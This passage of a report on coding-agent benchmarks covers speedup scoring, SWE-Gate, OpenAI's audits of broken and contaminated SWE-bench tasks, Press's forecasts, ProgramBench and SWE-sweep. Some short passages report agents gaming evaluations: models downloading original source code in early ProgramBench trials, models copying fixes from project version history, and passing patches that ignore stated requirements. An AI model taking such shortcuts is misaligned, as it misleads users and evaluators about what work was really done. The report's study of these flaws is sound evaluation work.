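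The harmonic mean also stops one very large speedup from dominating the score. If an agent made one of the 154 programs a thousand times faster and left the others unchanged, the ordinary average would be about 7.5 and the harmonic mean about 1.01. But programs that are hard to speed up hold the score down. If half the tasks stay at 1, the overall score can't reach 2 however well the agent does on the rest. This matters because results are very uneven. *SEDIMA* (2026) reports on agents that repeatedly modify their best programs and keep the improvements. Speedups on many of the low-level routines stayed near 1, while those on optimisation and control problems were much larger.

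A high speedup does not show that an agent has found a new algorithm. In another of *RL4RLA*'s tasks, the reference solver fits a statistical model by repeating an improvement step 50 times. If the answer settles after ten steps, an agent that stops there gets a speedup of about five without any new mathematics. Translating slow Python into a faster language can have a similar effect. Both are useful engineering, but telling them apart from a discovery requires reading the code. The size of the speedup also depends on how inefficient the reference program was.

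Shi and colleagues found that leading models were close to the maximum on competitive programming problems and improving quickly at fixing issues, but still struggled to make software faster. Stanford AIMS's *AlgoTune* data page, which covers 18 models, marks the benchmark as not yet saturated. The page also converts each speedup to pass or fail, counting 1 or above as a pass. A program that only matches the reference's speed therefore passes, and the results no longer show the size of each speedup, which AlgoTune was designed to measure.

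### Passing the tests and doing the job

Both benchmarks use software to decide whether the agent did its job, which may miss problems a reviewer would notice. The Requests patch passed every test, but a reviewer would probably have asked the agent to use the existing function. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often passing patches break requirements of this kind.

They collected requests that maintainers had made when reviewing real pull requests, and kept those that a test could check. They then used language models to help build 303 repair tasks around these requests in 75 Python projects. In one task, a data-analysis library silently accepts a type of data that it can't export. The agent has to make it report an error, and the error message must also name the unsupported type. One test checks that an error appears and a second checks its wording, so a patch can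 pass the first and fail the second.

Four models attempted the tasks in mini-SWE-agent, with the additional requirement stated in their instructions. Together they produced 644 patches that passed the functional tests, but 221 of these (34%) broke the requirement. GPT-5.5, the strongest of the four, fixed the fault in 74.9% of the tasks, but it both fixed the fault and met the requirement in only 52.8%. That second figure fell to 41.3% when the instructions left out the requirement, so agents do use such guidance but don't follow it reliably. Stating the requirement also lowered the other three models' rate of fixing faults by 3 to 10 percentage points, perhaps because they had more to get right at once. Each model made only one attempt per task with the requirement stated and one without.

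Press and his colleagues chose places in the code where a natural repair could break the requirement, discarded those where any sensible repair would satisfy it, and inserted the bugs themselves. The 34% is therefore not an estimate of how many SWE-bench successes a maintainer would reject. The result does show that an agent can pass the functional tests while ignoring an explicit instruction, and that a benchmark with only functional tests would count this as a success.

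Tests can also reject correct repairs. When Shi and colleagues reviewed the hardest tasks from more than 30 benchmarks, they rejected about a third as broken. In one task from SWE-bench Pro, a separate benchmark of the same kind, the tests required specific log-message wording that was missing from the instructions, so a correct repair would fail. A resolve rate can therefore overstate or understate how much useful work an agent does.

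The overstatement is the more serious problem for Press's goal of completing tasks without human help. If about three in ten of an agent's passing patches break a requirement, someone still has to read every passing patch to find them. Tests like SWE-Gate's would catch some of these faults, although He and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet turn every review comment into a test. Such faults can also enter the training data. SWE-smith selected its training examples by whether the patch passed the tests, so it would have accepted a run like the Requests one, which needlessly duplicated an existing function.

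## What Press counts as progress: from fixing a reported bug to working without instructions

Press tends to state his hopes as benchmark scores, so most of them are easy to check. Nearly all are for the share of whole tasks a system completes on a test that was very hard at first.

### Targets and forecasts

When Press and his colleagues were building SWE-agent, the best score on SWE-bench was about 2%, and they hoped to reach 6%. Forward Future reports that they struggled for weeks to get the agent to edit files correctly, until John Yang suggested the linter. The finished agent solved 12.47% of the tasks, about twice their goal and above the 10% threshold that Press singles out on his web page.

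SWE-bench was too easy at launch by the "-200%" standard Press later set for new benchmarks, which have to outlast several generations of models. But a small team building an agent needs a goal it can reach in months.

Around the end of 2024, Press hoped to see open models with 40 billion parameters score 40% on SWE-bench Lite and 6% on SciCode. The following year, his group's 32-billion-parameter SWE-smith model scored 40.2% on SWE-bench Verified. That doesn't settle whether it could score 40% on Lite, because reviewers had removed many vague or unfair tasks from Verified but never reviewed Lite. On its *SWE-bench Verified* page, last updated on 1 September 2026, the model-testing company Vals AI lists a score of 86.0% for Qwen 3.8 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. A model that scores so far above 40% on Verified would very probably score at least 40% on Lite.

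The SciCode part of Press's hope is harder to check. He must have meant whole problems, since the best models already solved about a quarter of the subproblems, but the scores Artificial Analysis publishes for newer models count subproblems.

Press also expected large gains from training models for tasks with many steps. The clearest evidence is SWE-smith, whose training data raised one model's score by 33.4 points. Vals AI's results cover more models but are less direct evidence. The company ran almost every model in mini-SWE-agent and grouped the tasks by how long they would take a programmer.

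| Model in mini-SWE-agent | All 500 tasks | Under 15 minutes | 15 minutes to 1 hour | 1 to 4 hours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 69.0% | 84% | 65% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.4% | 88% | 75% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 92% | 81% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | 98% | 97% | 90% |

Between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5, scores rose by 14 points on the shortest tasks and by 64 points on those of one to four hours. Scores on the short tasks had little room to rise, and Claude Opus 5 eliminated close to nine in ten of GPT-5's failures in each of the three groups. Companies also change many things between models. The table therefore fits Press's expectation but doesn't show that multi-step training caused the larger gain on long tasks.

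In his boldest forecast, Press speculated in the Forward Future interview that in ten to fifteen years "there might not be a need for traditional programmers". AI would do most of the coding, and people would specify what they wanted and check the results. The interview took place shortly before the release of SWE-agent 1.0, so nobody can judge the forecast until the mid-2030s at the earliest. Kilian Lieret, interviewed alongside him, was more cautious. He argued that models learn from old code and will always lag behind the newest practice, so a team can't rely on them to lead the adoption of a new standard. An agent that can read the new standard's documentation while it works should be less limited by its training, but somebody still has to decide that the standard is worth adopting.

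### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on Vals AI's list at 97.0%, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%. The gap between first and third place was only four tasks out of 500. Prices differed much more, at about $0.10 per task for DeepSeek's model and $1.29 for Anthropic's. Vals AI has archived the benchmark as saturated and no longer runs it on new models.

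OpenAI had abandoned SWE-bench Verified months earlier, when the best score was 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) gave faulty tests and contamination as the reasons.

OpenAI looked for faulty tests in the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, and its tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned. A correct solution that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the task description left out. A change to a mathematics library, for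 example, had fixed three issues, and the tests checked all three although the task described only one. A further 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 found difficult, where faulty tests were most likely. The 82 tasks are about 16% of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI had estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were invalid.

OpenAI described the faulty tasks as extremely difficult or impossible for even the best model or person. If so, solving every sound task and no faulty one would give a score of about 84%. Claude Opus 5 solved 485 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones. Perhaps OpenAI's reviewers were too pessimistic and a good model can often guess a function's name from the project's conventions, or the models may have been exposed to the answers beforehand.

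OpenAI found evidence of the second. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter named `edit_only`, which was not in the task description. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three other models about every task. GPT-5 could see the maintainers' fix and had 15 turns to draw out any details the other model had memorized. For the strongest cases, a separate model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. Given a short hint, GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact condition the maintainers had added to Django's login code. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave the details of a fix from only the task's ID number. All three models had therefore memorized some of the tasks,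 but OpenAI didn't publish how many.

This kind of contamination is hard to prevent because, even if a developer removes the benchmark from its training data, any later copy of Django still contains the repairs.

Press and his co-authors do not appear to have published a direct reply to the audit. Press's argument from the benchmark's low scores at launch doesn't rebut the audit, because OpenAI's evidence concerns models released about two years later. Contamination probably doesn't explain the whole rise from 2% to 97%, but it makes the last 10 or 15 percentage points nearly impossible to interpret.

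### The replacement had the same faults

In February, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks, 731 of them public. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

An automated filter first picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one by running the tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process classed 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, as broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each suspicious task and put the number at 249, or 34.1%. The faults included overly strict tests and missing requirements, as in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI also found misleading instructions and tests that an incomplete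 solution could pass.

Even the lower count of broken tasks leaves only 531 sound ones. A score of 80.3% means about 587 successes, so at least 56 must have come on broken tasks. Thin tests could account for some of these, and copying for others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' version history. Scale, the company behind SWE-bench Pro, released a second version with 642 validated tasks on 22 September, according to Morph, which sells tools for coding agents.

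OpenAI traced many of the faults to the source of the tasks. Maintainers and contributors often settle what a change should do in a long conversation, then write tests for the version they agreed on. The issue alone may not tell enough to someone who missed that conversation. OpenAI now prefers benchmarks with tasks written for them by experienced developers, whereas Press prefers tasks that arise naturally. But experts can also leave out necessary information when they write problems for a benchmark, as SciCode's missing conventions showed. Writing new tasks helps more with contamination than with missing information, because no public copy of the answer exists at the start.

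### A goal, or a program to copy

Press's later benchmarks also give the agent less guidance. In SWE-bench, a user has already noticed the fault and described it. CodeClash, from November 2025, gives the agent a goal instead of a task, according to the SWE-bench website. Models write programs that compete against one another, for instance in a game, and revise their code between rounds. Each model has to work out what would help it win. Scores depend on the opponents, so models can't memorise a fixed list of answers or all reach a maximum score. But a win shows only that one program was better than another, which may be weak evidence that either was good.

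*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret et al., May 2026) tests whether an agent can rebuild an entire program without its source code. Press is the last of the paper's twelve authors. The agent receives the working program and its documentation. It then chooses a programming language, designs the structure and writes everything, including the instructions for building the finished program. The 200 tasks range from small command-line tools to FFmpeg, which processes video, and the database SQLite.

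The agent can run the original program on any input and observe the result. It can't read the program file, so it can't convert the program back into code, and it has no internet access. In early trials without these restrictions, some models downloaded the original source code.

To score the result, the team used agents to generate many different inputs, a technique known as fuzzing, and recorded how the original program responded. Hidden tests give the new program the same inputs and compare its behaviour. There are more than 248,000 tests, about 1,240 per program on average. The tests check only what the program does, so the agent can name its functions freely, which avoids the most common fault OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. The original program passes every test, so a perfect score is possible. The agent still has to think to try the inputs that reveal unusual behaviour.

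A rebuilt program counts as solved only if it passes all its tests. The ProgramBench website also reports how many programs pass at least 95%, but explains why this isn't the main score. Some programs have almost 15,000 tests, so a copy could pass 95% and still fail nearly 750. Many tests are also very easy, such as checking that the program prints its help text, so a poor copy can pass many of them. And one failure may matter more than hundreds of successes, as when a file compressor restores 99 files perfectly but corrupts the hundredth.

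At launch, no model had fully rebuilt any of the programs, and the best had passed 95% of the tests on 3% of them. Lieret (2026) announced the first complete success on 12 May, a week after the paper appeared. GPT-5.5 had fully rebuilt one program at two settings that give it more time to reason, once in C and once in Python. The extra reasoning also raised the share of programs on which it passed 95% of the tests, from 1.5% at its default setting to 13.5% at its highest.

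By 22 October, the best result on the 95% measure was 70.5%, or 141 of the 200 programs, so most of the work that had looked out of reach in May was now possible. But the measure can't show how many of those 141 programs a user could safely use in place of the original. On the main measure, the top score on the official leaderboard was 0.5%, a single program, on 11 May. Secondary sources disagree about how far it has risen since.

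Contamination may be a concern here too, because all 200 programs are open source and models have certainly seen their code. The team's best evidence against memorisation is that scores didn't change drastically when models had to write each program in a different language from the original. This is stronger evidence than low scores at launch, but a model could still remember a program's design and translate it. Later models would need the same check.

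ProgramBench is hard more because of the amount of work than because of uncertainty about what to do. A working program is an unusually complete specification, since any question about how the copy should behave can be settled by checking the original. People who commission software rarely have a specification that complete. The benchmark therefore tests the coding half of Press's forecast about programmers much more than the half about deciding what the software should do.

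### Finding bugs that nobody has reported

SWE-sweep gives an agent only a project's code, and the agent must find and fix the bugs. In *全新代码智能体基准 SWE-sweep 发布* (2026), Yang Liang of the Chinese news site DoNews reports that researchers from Meta, Harvard, Stanford and other institutions released it in October. The benchmark covers 4,100 past bugs in 100 open-source projects. The researchers chose versions of the code in which many of these bugs were present at once. They kept only bugs that a careful reader could recognise from the project itself, such as a function that doesn't do what its comments describe.

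As in SWE-bench, a repair has to pass a hidden test without breaking the existing ones. If the agent breaks anything that used to work, it scores zero for the whole project. This matters more than in SWE-bench because an agent making dozens of changes has many more chances to break something, and a later change sometimes undoes an earlier repair.

GPT-6 Astra repaired the most bugs, 9.5%, or about four out of 41 per project. It cost an average of $32.50 per project, or roughly $8 per repaired bug. GPT-5.6 Sol repaired 4.7%, or about two bugs per project, at a cost of $72.30. Most of the other models repaired fewer than 1%. All the models ran in mini-SWE-agent, and the researchers found no clear advantage in more elaborate scaffolds such as Claude Code and Codex. These scores predate GPT-6.2 Astra.

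GPT-5.6 Sol solved 96.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, where it had a description of each fault, but under 5% of the bugs in SWE-sweep, where it had none. The benchmarks use different projects and bugs, and contamination may have raised the SWE-bench Verified score, so the gap doesn't show exactly how much a bug report helps. It is still too large to dismiss. Without a report, the agent doesn't know that a fault exists or which behaviour is wrong, so it has to question every part of the project.

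Other researchers have built similar tests. *Active-SWE* (2026) tests whether agents can find and repair bugs without a report, using 1,663 tasks in several programming languages. *PROBE* (2026) focuses on the search, comparing what agents find in a past version of each of 20 projects with 2,457 bugs that the maintainers later fixed. The agents tended to agree with one another about where the bugs were, but not with the maintainers.

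That result makes SWE-sweep's low scores harder to interpret, because agents get no credit for fixing a real bug that isn't on the benchmark's list. Maintainers mostly fix bugs that users run into, while an agent reading the code may find one that no user has encountered. An agent could therefore do useful work and score close to zero. But agreement among agents doesn't prove that the bugs they find are real, since models with similar training may produce the same false alarms. Someone would have to check the unlisted bugs one by one, and a maintainer might reasonably decide that many of them weren't worth fixing.
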